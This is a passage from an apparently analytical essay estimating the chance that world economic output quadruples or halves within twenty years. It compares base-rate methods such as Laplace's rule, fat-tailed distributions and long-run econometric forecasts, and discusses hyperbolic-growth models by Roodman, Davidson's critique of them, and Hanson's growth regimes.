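The national cases are better evidence about how quickly a society can change. For an economy to quadruple in twenty years, people have to build power stations, factories, roads and housing, learn new jobs and often move to new cities, and firms and governments have to reorganise. Japan, South Korea and China did this fast enough to grow 8 to 10% a year for two decades, compared with the world's usual 3%.

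Large countries have grown this fast too. China had more than a billion people during its fastest twenty years. The fourteen Asian economies in the Groningen data set, which include China and India, held about half of the world's population in the 1990s. Their combined output rose by a factor of 3.6 between 1976 and 1996, or 6.6% a year. Using the Penn World Table's lower growth for China reduces that factor to about 3.4. About half of the world's population has therefore come fairly close to quadrupling its output in twenty years, although the other half supplied technology and bought exports.

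These cases support growth of 7 to 10% a year more strongly than anything faster. The United Arab Emirates, which had the record multiple, grew by only 13% a year, and much of that came from immigration. Guyana's 47% has lasted only a few years, in a tiny economy using imported equipment. No country has come near 30% a year for two decades. The fast growers could also adopt proven technology, often decades' worth of it. To grow at their pace for twenty years, the whole world would need either a much wider spread of existing technology or a comparable supply of new technology.

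## What probability follows from an event that has never happened?

World output has never quadrupled or halved over any twenty-year period on record, so the simple base rate of each event is zero. Zero is a poor forecast because a short record can miss a rare event. If the true chance were 5% in each period, ten periods would pass without the event 60% of the time. Statisticians have several methods for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. For a fourfold rise in the next twenty years, these methods give answers from about 8% to less than 0.01%, and most of that range comes from their assumptions rather than the data.

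### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the best-known method in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an event that has never happened, this is

probability = 1/(n + 2)

Suppose an event has the same unknown chance p in every period, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. We can treat p as a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each period adds another random point to the line, and the event happens if the new point lands to the left of p. After n periods without the event, p is the leftmost of n + 1 points. The event happens in the next period only if the next point lands to the left of all of them. Each of the n + 2 points is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance is 1/(n + 2).

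The ten separate twenty-year periods since 1820 give a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. Counting from the year 1 instead gives about a hundred periods and a probability of 1/102, or 1.0%.

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. With no data (n = 0), the rule gives a 50% chance of a fourfold rise and a 50% chance of a halving, so it gives no probability to anything in between. Treating the fourfold rise, the halving and everything else as three outcomes changes the formula to 1/(n + 3), or 7.7% after ten periods. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more initial weight to values of p near 0 and 1. The formula then becomes 0.5/(n + 1), or 4.5% after ten periods and 0.5% after a hundred.

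Both rules add imaginary observations to the real ones. Laplace's adds one period with the event and one without, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of each. When the real count is zero, the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary observations, so halving them roughly halves the answer. Another method avoids imaginary observations by finding the values of p that would make the record surprising. If p were above 26%, ten periods would pass without the event less than 5% of the time. With a hundred periods, the limit is 3%. So the record since 1820 rules out a high chance of a fourfold rise, but it doesn't show whether the chance is 5% or 0.05%.

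In his own example, Laplace used five thousand years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The same warning applies to world output, because we know much more about it than the fact that two events haven't happened.

### How many periods are there?

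The rule also assumes that the periods are independent and alike. Twenty-year periods that start a year apart share nineteen years, so each adds almost no new information to the one before. A forecaster with yearly figures from 1820 to 2025 who counted all 186 overlapping periods (1820–40, 1821–41 and so on) would get a probability of 0.5%, but would overstate the evidence behind it. In a more extreme example, Müller and Watson's *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (2016) tested a forecasting method on daily US share returns from 1926 to 2014, which gave 23,145 overlapping half-year periods but only 178 non-overlapping ones.

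Overlapping periods are still useful for finding extremes. A count that starts in 1820 and moves in steps of twenty years includes 1940–60 and 1960–80 but misses 1950–70, the fastest period of all. Checking every starting year makes the count less likely to miss a fourfold rise that straddles two periods, but the 186 overlapping periods aren't independent observations, because the record contains only ten separate twenty-year periods.

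Even separate periods may not be fully independent, because growth depends on population trends and technologies that last for decades. If the ten periods contained only as much information as five independent ones, Laplace's rule would give 14%.

Going back to the year 1 gives a hundred periods, but most of them are weak evidence about how likely output is to quadruple or halve in twenty years. A fourfold rise was close to impossible while incomes stayed near subsistence, and the early estimates could have missed a halving.

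### Using the size of past growth

Laplace's rule does not account for how close the world has come to the threshold. World output has also never tripled or grown a hundredfold in twenty years, so the rule gives each a probability of 8.3%. Together, these probabilities imply no chance of a multiple between 3 and 100, which is absurd.

A better method uses the multiples themselves. The figures reported earlier cover ten separate twenty-year periods, nine from 1820 to 2000 and one from 2005 to 2025. The estimated growth rate changes partway through two of the nineteenth-century periods, so calculating their multiples means assuming steady growth before and after the change. The ten multiples are 1.11, 1.21, 1.42, 1.52, 1.20, 1.68, 1.86, 2.40, 1.90 and 1.90.

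Because growth compounds, it makes sense to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of the ten multiples have a mean of 0.454, which corresponds to a multiple of 1.57, and a standard deviation of 0.249. The logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so a fourfold rise is

(1.386 − 0.454)/0.249 = 3.7

standard deviations above the mean. A halving is 4.6 below it. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance of a fourfold rise is about 1 in 11,000 and the chance of a halving is about 1 in 500,000.

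Those figures treat the mean and standard deviation as known, when they are estimates from ten numbers. The standard correction replaces the normal curve with a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape but makes extreme values more likely. Its tails are fatter when it has fewer degrees of freedom, and here it has nine. With this correction, the chance of a fourfold rise increases to 0.3%, more than thirty times the earlier figure, and the chance of a halving increases to 0.09%.

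The correction also makes the answer less sensitive to the choice of periods. If we use only the five periods since 1920, when growth was faster and steadier, the chance of a fourfold rise is about 1 in 70 million under the normal curve, while the corrected figure is almost unchanged at 0.4%.

The correction still assumes that the distribution is normal. If it has fat tails, extreme outcomes are even more likely. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its middle half is as wide as the normal curve's, gives 1.2% for a fourfold rise and 0.7% for a halving. We can't tell from ten observations which curve is right, because none of them is in the tails.

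Yearly data help somewhat. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a report by US scientific advisers, lists growth in output per person for a group of 25 mostly rich countries from 1871 to 2009. Growth averaged 1.7% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. It was −10.3% in 1945 and −13.3% in 1946. Under a normal distribution, a year as bad as 1946 should come about once in 3.5 million years. Growth in the best year, 1943, was 7.8%, only two standard deviations above the average and slightly lower than a normal distribution would predict for the best year.

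All the evidence for fat tails comes from falls in output. Wars and depressions can destroy a lot of output quickly, but no boom has raised output comparably fast. This is a reason to take the fat-tailed estimate more seriously for a halving than for a fourfold rise. However, a bad year affects a twenty-year multiple much less if a recovery follows. World output grew by a factor of 1.86 from 1940 to 1960, despite the collapse at the end of the war.

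Surveys of experts have the same problem with tails. Davidson examined one in which every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Normal curves fitted their answers well and implied a chance of explosive growth far below 1%. But the survey didn't cover outcomes the experts thought less than 10% likely, so their answers are also compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth, though Davidson doubts that they believed this.

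### How often does the record fall?

A fourfold rise would also break the record for the fastest twenty-year growth, and record-breaking has its own base rate. If growth in each of n periods is independent and follows the same distribution, each period is equally likely to be the fastest, so the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a record. For the eleventh period, that is 1 in 11, or 9%. This holds for any distribution, fat-tailed or not.

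The record was actually broken much more often than that. Counting the first period as a record, as the formula does, seven of the ten periods were the fastest up to that point. The expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.9, and the chance of seven or more is about 0.3%. Some of the early records depend on how the nineteenth-century estimates are spaced, but Maddison's broader periods show a similar pattern. Growth reached a new high in 1870–1913, fell short of that high in 1913–50, and then rose to more than double it in 1950–73.

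Growth was trending upwards, so the periods were not alike. That trend stopped after the postwar boom, and no twenty-year period since has beaten 1950–70. A forecaster in 1960 would have had good reason to put the chance of a new record well above 1/n. For a forecaster today, the chance depends on how likely the earlier trend is to resume.

A new record could still fall well short of 4. Among the ten periods, each new record beat the previous one by between 7% and 29%. The highest of the ten was 2.40, so reaching 4 would take a jump of 67%. If the margins, in logarithms, follow an exponential distribution with the same average as in the past, about 2% of new records would exceed the old one by at least that much. Multiplying this by the 9% chance of a record gives about a 0.2% chance of reaching 4.

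The same reasoning gives a 9% chance that the next period will be the slowest of the eleven. But the first period, at 1.11, is still the slowest, so there are no past cases of a new low from which to estimate the chance of falling all the way to 0.5.

### Statistical forecasts of long-run growth

Economists have built more elaborate models, largely to estimate the costs of climate change, which depend on how rich the world becomes. *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses data on output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It treats each country's output per person as the sum of a common global trend, which follows the rich countries, and the country's gap from that trend. In the model, the gaps close very slowly, often over centuries, and the growth rate of the common trend can drift for decades before returning to its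 long-run average.

The model's median forecast is that world output per person will grow 2.05% a year over fifty years, with about a two-thirds chance that the rate will be between 1.03% and 3.00%. If population keeps growing at 0.9% a year, total output would grow 1.8-fold in twenty years at the median rate, and between 1.5-fold and 2.2-fold across that range. The median may be a little high. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, report that existing studies generally expect growth in output per person to keep slowing.

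To get a probability for our thresholds, we have to convert the fifty-year forecast to a twenty-year one. Yearly shocks have less time to cancel out over twenty years. In the model, they add 3.33²/h to the variance of average growth over h years, so the shorter period raises the standard deviation from about 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. With population growth of 0.9% a year, output per person would have to grow by 6.2% a year for total output to quadruple, and shrink by 4.3% a year for it to halve. Under a normal distribution, the chance of quadrupling is about 0.02% and the chance of halving is far below one in a million.

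These tail probabilities are much less reliable than the middle of the forecast. The width of the range depends on how far the trend growth rate can drift, and Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data provide almost no information about that drift. Their estimate of it after seeing the data was nearly the same as what they had assumed beforehand. When they made the assumed drift 50% larger, the two-thirds range for world growth over a hundred years widened from 1.06–2.96% to 0.69–3.11%.

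Müller and Watson's earlier method, applied only to the United States, already includes fatter tails. Using data from 1901 to 2014, it gives a 90% range of −0.1% to 4.3% a year for growth in output per person over the next 25 years. If the world followed the same rates, with population growth as before, world output would multiply by 1.2 to 2.8 over twenty years. A Student-t distribution with twelve degrees of freedom, the form their method uses, fits both their 67% and 90% ranges. Extrapolating from it gives about a 0.3% chance of a fourfold rise and a 0.01% chance of a halving.

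The choice of years again makes a large difference. With only data from after the Second World War, the 90% range shrinks to 0.7–3.0%. Müller and Watson point out that yearly US growth was about three times as variable in 1901–46 as it was afterwards. They calculate that their method, applied in 1946, would have given a 67% range of 0.1–3.7% for growth over the next 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1%, and the calmer postwar data would have justified a range of only 1.3–2.4%. A statistical forecast can therefore give a range that is far too wide if growth later becomes steadier, or too narrow if growth becomes more variable.

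Tests against past data moderately support the central ranges of these forecasts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested ranges that should contain the true growth rate 68% of the time, for horizons of up to fifty years. For several models, the ranges came close to that rate in the median country, although the results varied a lot between countries. Müller and colleagues ran their model as if forecasting from 1977, 1987 and 1997. The 1977 run was too optimistic about how countries would do relative to the global trend, with 57% of them landing in the bottom quarter of its predictions after twenty years. The later runs did better. None of these tests can check a probability of 1 in 1,000, which would require thousands of independent cases.

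Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) cut off the tails when they adapted the 113-country model for US climate policy in *The Social Cost of Carbon*. Some of the model's simulations had growth above 5% a year until 2300, which implied an average world income of more than $10 billion. They attributed such results to the model's assumed distributions rather than its data, so they limited each country's growth using historical extremes and a survey of growth economists. Over fifty years, the historical extremes for output per person were −2.4% a year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 7.0% in Equatorial Guinea.

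A cap like this makes sense for estimating climate damage over three centuries, but using it as evidence about unprecedented growth would be circular, because it partly assumes that the future will stay within the range of the past. Rennert and colleagues also excluded one expert's answers from the survey, which allowed for events that would end civilisation, because they fell outside the survey's scope and distorted the combined results. That may have been right for their purpose, but such events are among the main ways world output could halve. Models of output per person also miss a halving caused by mass deaths, since survivors might remain about as productive as before.

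### The argument from ignorance

All these methods assume that growth over the next twenty years will come from the same process as past growth. Davidson argues that we don't understand that process well enough to be confident of this. In the data he uses, annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He says it would be strange to rule out another rise without knowing why growth rose before. Output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 120 years, but he doesn't consider that enough evidence to rule one out.

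A simple calculation supports him on this point. Suppose that lasting changes in growth arrive at random, with the same chance in every twenty-year period. If that chance is 1%, the probability of six steady periods in a row is 94%. If it is 10%, the probability is still 53%. The steady record favours the lower figure by less than two to one, which is very weak evidence. Laplace's rule, applied to six periods without a change, puts the chance of a change in the next one at 1/8, or 12.5%.

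But a change could raise or lower growth, and most changes would be too small to matter here. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of the same research, Davidson (2021) gives at least a 10% chance that AI will drive explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance that growth will slow so much by 2100 that output doubles only about every fifty years. The 10% estimate is based on arguments about AI as well as on ignorance, and it covers eighty years.

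According to the summary, growth seems to have risen until about the year 1, slowed for the next thousand years and then picked up again. A forecaster in the year 1000 would have been wrong to conclude that growth had peaked, but would also have been wrong for centuries if they had predicted a big acceleration in every twenty-year period.

For output to rise fourfold in twenty years, growth would have to go from about 3.3% a year to 7.2%, a factor of 2.2. The ten separate twenty-year periods since 1820 give nine steps from one period to the next. Growth rose by at least that factor in one of them, from 0.9% a year in 1900–20 to 2.6% in 1920–40. One in nine is a surprisingly high base rate, but that jump was largely a recovery from the First World War, and it took growth only slightly above the 2.1% of 1880–1900. Growth today isn't depressed in that way, so a similar jump would have to come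 from something new.

The argument from ignorance is therefore a good reason to distrust the tiny probabilities that come from normal curves, but it gives only a rough ceiling of 12.5% on the probability of a change of any kind.

### The estimates compared

The most useful estimates for a fourfold rise account for both the size of past multiples and the uncertainty in the fitted curve, and they run from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Laplace's 8.3% is too high because it doesn't account for how far past growth fell short of the threshold, and the normal-curve figures are too low because they assume the fitted model is right. The estimates for a halving are lower but less trustworthy, since most leave out the disasters most likely to cause one. None of the figures includes evidence specific to AI.

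| Method | Main assumption | Fourfold rise | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | ten periods since 1820 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Laplace's rule | a hundred periods since year 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | ten periods since 1820 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | a hundred periods since year 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Normal curve | mean and spread of the ten multiples known exactly | 0.009% | 0.0002% |
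| Student-t, 9 degrees of freedom | normal curve, with mean and spread estimated | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | fat tails in both directions | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Record-breaking | 1 in 11 chance of a record, with margins like past ones | 0.2% | no estimate |
| Müller and colleagues' model | normal tails, adjusted to twenty years | 0.02% | under 0.0001% |
| Müller and Watson's method | world growth as uncertain as US growth since 1901 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
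| Argument from ignorance | six steady periods, then a change of unknown size and direction | under 12.5% | under 12.5% |

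## Does growth speed up as the world economy gets larger?

The world economy has tended to grow faster as it got larger over the past 12,000 years, but not over the past 50. In Roodman's estimates, world output took more than 6,000 years to double from its level in 10,000 BCE, about 1,100 years from its level in the year 1, 260 years from 1500 and 60 years from 1820. It took 15 years to double from its 1950 level, then 21 years from 1970 and 19 years from 2000.

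Most statistical forecasts treat growth as varying around an average. If growth instead speeds up as the economy gets larger, an average of past rates is too low a forecast, because the economy is larger now than it has ever been.

### The forecast of infinite population

This line of research began in 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population may do better than a smaller one instead of running short of food.

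In exponential growth, the percentage rate stays the same however large the population gets. In von Foerster's formula, the rate rises in proportion to the population, so twice as many people grow twice as fast. The fitted curve was very close to

population = 179 billion / years left until late 2026

This formula gives 1.8 billion people a hundred years before its end date, 3.6 billion fifty years before, and infinity on the date itself. In hyperbolic growth like this, the percentage growth rate rises with size, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The three researchers named Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, though their estimate had a margin of about five years either way. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article for the university's alumni, describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek.

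World population in 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. It had kept up with the formula until about 1993, but by 2019 the formula gave 24 billion people and the actual population was 7.6 billion. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026).

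The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell away from the curve. This was hard to see in the total, which had been running ahead of the curve and did not drop below it until a quarter of a century later. A good match between a curve and the level of a series is therefore weak evidence that growth is still following the curve.

### From population to output

Von Foerster's group had only a loose account of why more people should mean faster growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a tighter one by combining two older ideas. The first is that any number of people can use an idea at once, so a population with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology twice as fast. The second is Malthus's, that technology limits how many people can live. In symbols, with c and k as constants:

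growth rate of technology = c × population

population = k × technology

Since population is proportional to technology, the two grow at the same rate, and so

growth rate of population = c × population

which is von Foerster's law. Kremer found that it described most of history well. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those that started with more people went on to have faster technological change and faster population growth. This comparison is stronger evidence than the fit to world population, because the world has only one history and many different curves can be drawn through it.

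*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) extended the argument to output. Between the years 1 and 1973, income per person above subsistence rose roughly in proportion to population, so total output rose roughly with the square of population. This relationship accounts for 99.8% of the variation in output, although any two series that curve steeply upwards will tend to match closely. If population is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches infinity, output is inversely proportional to the square of that time and reaches infinity on the same date.

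### Roodman's model

Roodman fitted a more general law directly to world output. Leaving out random shocks and a very small allowance for depreciation, it is

g = s·y^B

where y is world output, g is its growth rate, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is the same at every size. If B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's law for population. The square law for output corresponds to a B of 0.5.

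Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about 3.6 times as fast, and the growth rate doubles whenever output rises 3.5-fold.

The shocks represent plagues, wars, lucky inventions and everything else the equation leaves out. Shocks have lasting effects in this model because a smaller economy grows more slowly, so an economy shrunk by a plague takes longer to recover. Kremer's statistical method added a separate error to each period and did not carry it forward. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, his estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method.

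The data start in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each at 1990 prices, for a world output of $1.6 billion. They end in 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. Roodman first circulated the paper in 2020, and the May 2026 version has the same end date. He prefers not to start before 10,000 BCE, partly because language, which lets inventions spread quickly, is only 40,000 to 50,000 years old. When he fitted the model to a million years of data, it implied a 98% chance that early humans would never reach an economic take-off.

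The model does much better from 10,000 BCE onwards. Most of the actual figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulated histories, and a rival model with no link between size and growth fits far worse (p < 0.001). The date when growth takes off varies enormously across the simulated histories, from 3000 BCE or earlier in one to later than 5000 CE, if at all, in others.

Starting from 2019 output, the median year in which the model reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% margin of 16 years either way on that median. The modeled chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. Both the margin and the tiny probability depend on the equation being exactly right.

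Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the date. Scaling the early estimates down by their full range of uncertainty moved Roodman's median only to 2050, and scaling them up moved it only to 2043. The treatment of recent decades matters much more, since using yearly data after 1950, instead of one figure per decade, moves the median to 2073.

The date has also moved later as new data have come in. With data ending in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the median to 2047. De Long's output series, also cut off in 2000, gave a median of 2022.

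### Where growth has left the curve

The next table compares the growth rate the fitted equation gives for an economy of each size with the growth that followed. The equation's rates leave out shocks and depreciation. The actual growth figures come from Roodman's output series, except in the last row, which uses IMF growth rates to 2025.

| Year | World output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth from the equation | Actual average growth until the next date |
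|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 120 | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| 1500 | 274 | 0.33% | 0.31% |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870 | 1,128 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1970 | 13,751 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 1990 | 27,133 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000 | 36,806 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1% | about 3% |

The equation matches the broad pattern, a rise in growth from a few hundredths of a per cent a year to several per cent, but not its timing. Growth was well above the rate the equation predicts from 1820 to 1970, roughly matched it for the next twenty years and has been below it since 1990.

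All these rates come from a curve fitted to the whole period, so comparing them with actual growth does not test forecasting. Roodman (2020) tested forecasting in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* by fitting the model, for each date, only to earlier data and simulating many paths forward. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those forecasts drew on the faster growth of the preceding decades. The four data points from 1990 onwards were all at low percentiles.

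If the model were correct, the results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each would be independent of the one before. Three very high results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break, as economists who divide history into growth regimes believe. The recent decline is just as systematic, since each result after 1960 ranks lower than the one before in the fit to all the data.

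The recent record also contradicts the claim that growth rises with size, whatever the value of s. Output in 2019 was 5.4 times its 1970 level. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about 2.5-fold over that period. Instead, it fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to between 3% and 4% in the 2000s and 2010s.

Recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, whereas the pandemic reduced world output by 2.7%. Because the model's shocks are so large, it is hard to refute with only a few years of data. On its median path, output grows by about half from 2019 to 2025. Actual output grew by about a fifth, but roughly one in five simulated paths shows growth that low or lower.

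### What the accelerating law implies for twenty years

Without shocks, we can solve the law exactly. Output grows by g × y a year, which is s·y^(1+B). It follows from calculus that y^(−B) falls by the same amount, B × s, every year. Dividing by its starting value, and writing g0 for the growth rate at the start, gives

multiple after t years = (1 − B·g0·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero after 1/(B·g0) years, when the multiple becomes infinite. If growth starts at 3% and B is 0.55, the bracket after twenty years is 1 − 0.55 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.67. Raising 0.67 to the power −1/0.55 gives 2.07, so output about doubles.

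| Growth at the start | Multiple if growth stays fixed | Multiple if growth accelerates | Growth after twenty years | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.6% | 91 |
| 3% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 61 |
| 3.5% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.7% | 52 |
| 4.9% | 2.7 | 4.1 | 10.6% | 37 |
| 7% | 4.1 | 14 | 30% | 26 |

(The rates compound continuously, so 3% here is 3.05% measured from one year to the next.)

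At today's growth rate, acceleration adds little over twenty years. It raises the multiple of output from 1.8 to 2.1, and growth is still below 5% a year at the end. Even with acceleration, a fourfold rise needs growth of nearly 4.9% a year at the start. So even if growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, we should still expect output to roughly double from today's starting point.

World output grew about 4.9% a year in the 1960s, so the formula gives a multiple of about 4 for 1970–90. The actual multiple was 2.0. One failure doesn't disprove a law with large random shocks, but this is the only time so far that observed growth has been fast enough for the law to imply a quadrupling.

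Roodman's fitted model forecasts much faster growth, mostly because it starts from the 7% in the bottom row. With shocks included, his parameters imply about an 80% chance that output will quadruple between 2019 and 2039, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will halve. The statistical estimates based on growth since 1820 put the chance of a quadrupling at around 1% or lower.

### Davidson's criticism

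Davidson, who worked with Roodman at the funder Open Philanthropy, objects to this starting point. Even with all the data up to 2019, the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%. The model calculates growth from the level of output, without directly using the recent growth rate. Output in 2019 was far above its twentieth-century average, so the model predicted that growth would be far above its own average for that century too.

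This error matters because growth accelerates slowly at first. With a B of 0.55, growth takes about 45 years to rise from 2% to 4%, 23 years from 4% to 8%, and 11 years from 8% to 16%. A model that starts at 7% leaves out most of that time. Growth in the richest economies has been about 2%, and Davidson points out that going from 2% to 7% takes as many doublings as going from 7% to 24%. By that measure, the model starts the world halfway to explosive growth.

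He then adjusted the model to start from lower rates and recalculated when growth would first reach 30% a year. The formula without shocks gives similar waiting times.

| Growth in 2020 | Davidson's median date for 30% growth | Wait without shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (unadjusted) | 2043 | 20 years |
| 3.5% | about 2075 | 46 years |
| 2% | 2110 or later | 85 years |

World output has grown by about 3.5% a year over the past two decades, so the 2075 date fits the current growth rate. The argument for starting at 2% is that some of the world's growth comes from poorer countries catching up, which will eventually end. With either starting rate, a fourfold rise by the 2040s is no longer the central forecast.

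The adjustment could be too large. Davidson notes that recent decades may have been unusually slow, in which case growth could return to the curve, as it did after the slow first millennium. But Roodman's tests support some adjustment. In his model, a decade of slow growth for the economy's size does not make another more likely. The data reject this (p = 0.007), because fast and slow spells tend to persist. Growth is therefore likely to stay below the curve for some time.

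Davidson also doubts that the model can date the arrival of advanced AI. Some people have argued that AI must be coming soon because explosive growth is due soon and only AI could cause it. That argument would have misled them for decades, since the predicted date of explosive growth kept moving later. Davidson thinks growth accelerated in the past because extra output supported extra people, who then had more ideas. He thinks this link broke around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they got richer. AI might restore the feedback loop in another form. In that case the model could help predict how growth behaves after advanced AI exists, but not when advanced AI will arrive.

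### What infinity might mean

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite either. He takes the projection seriously because ordinary economic theory produces it so easily. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, just as adding a second copy of the economy would, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the second generation each input rises by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

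Textbook growth models avoid this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman argues that such models assume steady growth rather than explain it. The most natural outside cause would be steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at much the same pace.

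Davidson once found this argument persuasive but now prefers models in which each improvement in technology takes more research than the last. In those models, a growing number of researchers produces steady rather than accelerating progress. These models can explain both the acceleration in growth before 1900 and its steadiness since, and they imply that growth will gradually slow if population levels off.

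A projection of infinity may still indicate where a model stops working. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette treat such infinities as signs of an approaching change of regime, in which some factor that the equation leaves out becomes important. Roodman suggests several such factors. New technology takes time to spread, and any delay rules out infinite output, although output could still become enormous. People would also change how much they invest as the economy changed. And production uses energy and natural resources, which his main model ignores.

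He tested the last of these in a simulated economy by adding a stock of natural resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production runs down. The extra resources made the take-off happen about a thousand years earlier. The take-off then used up the resources, and output fell almost to zero. A model with accelerating growth can therefore end in collapse without output becoming infinite.

Roodman concludes that the infinities are a sign of instability, and that world output might some day spike, plunge, or do both in turn. He suspects that a model of long-run growth can be stable or realistic, but not both. The evidence for acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for collapse. The tendency to accelerate comes from 12,000 years of data, while the collapse comes from a depletion rate that Roodman chose as an illustration and hopes is unrealistic. The collapse scenario shows that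 a boom could turn into a halving of output, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

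## Did growth rise in a few jumps, and how often do they come?

Growth may have sped up in a few jumps instead of smoothly. On this view, there have been three growth regimes (foraging, farming and industry), each with a roughly constant growth rate far higher than the one before. Growth of about 3% a year would then be normal for the industrial era, and a fourfold rise in output in twenty years would probably need a fourth regime. Two past changes are a very small sample. Estimates based on them put the chance of another change in the next twenty years anywhere from 0.002% to about 12%, depending on whether we count in years or in doublings of output, and on where we start counting.

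### Hanson's three regimes

The economist Robin Hanson put numbers on this view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, drafted in 1998 and revised in 2000. He took De Long's series for world output, replaced its pre-10,000 BCE figures with newer population estimates, and fitted curves to 54 data points covering two million years.

In his preferred model, the old and new economies each grow exponentially, and they combine as

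output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. A higher value makes the switch from old to new more sudden, and a value near 0 makes it very slow. Hanson's estimates were 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggests that farming replaced foraging quickly because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming, for instance, freed workers for factories.

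| Regime | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous regime | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | 9.2 by 2000 |

The 6.3 years is the doubling time that industry would eventually reach. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. He said this was because the slow change from farming was only half complete.

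Hanson forecast the next regime by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. Another speed-up of the same size would make output double every one to two weeks. The start date was harder to estimate. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, the next regime would have arrived by 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings of the new part of the economy moved the dates to 2067 and 2075. He also treated the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier regime. Brain size doubled about 16 times, which implied a date of 2072 or 2120, depending on how he counted. In the final version of December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new regime within a century.

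### How much can two transitions show?

Hanson's other model shows how fragile the extrapolation is. It adds up four exponential curves, has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, around 1730 and 1903, which made growth about 15 times and 4 times faster. Output would double every year if the next jump were like the first of these, and every four years if it were like the second. The same data therefore support doubling times from ten days to four years, depending on the model.

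Even if we accept exactly three regimes, we can't estimate the size of a third speed-up precisely from only two. The same Student-t correction we used for the twenty-year multiples gives a 90% range for its size of roughly 10 to 3,000 times.

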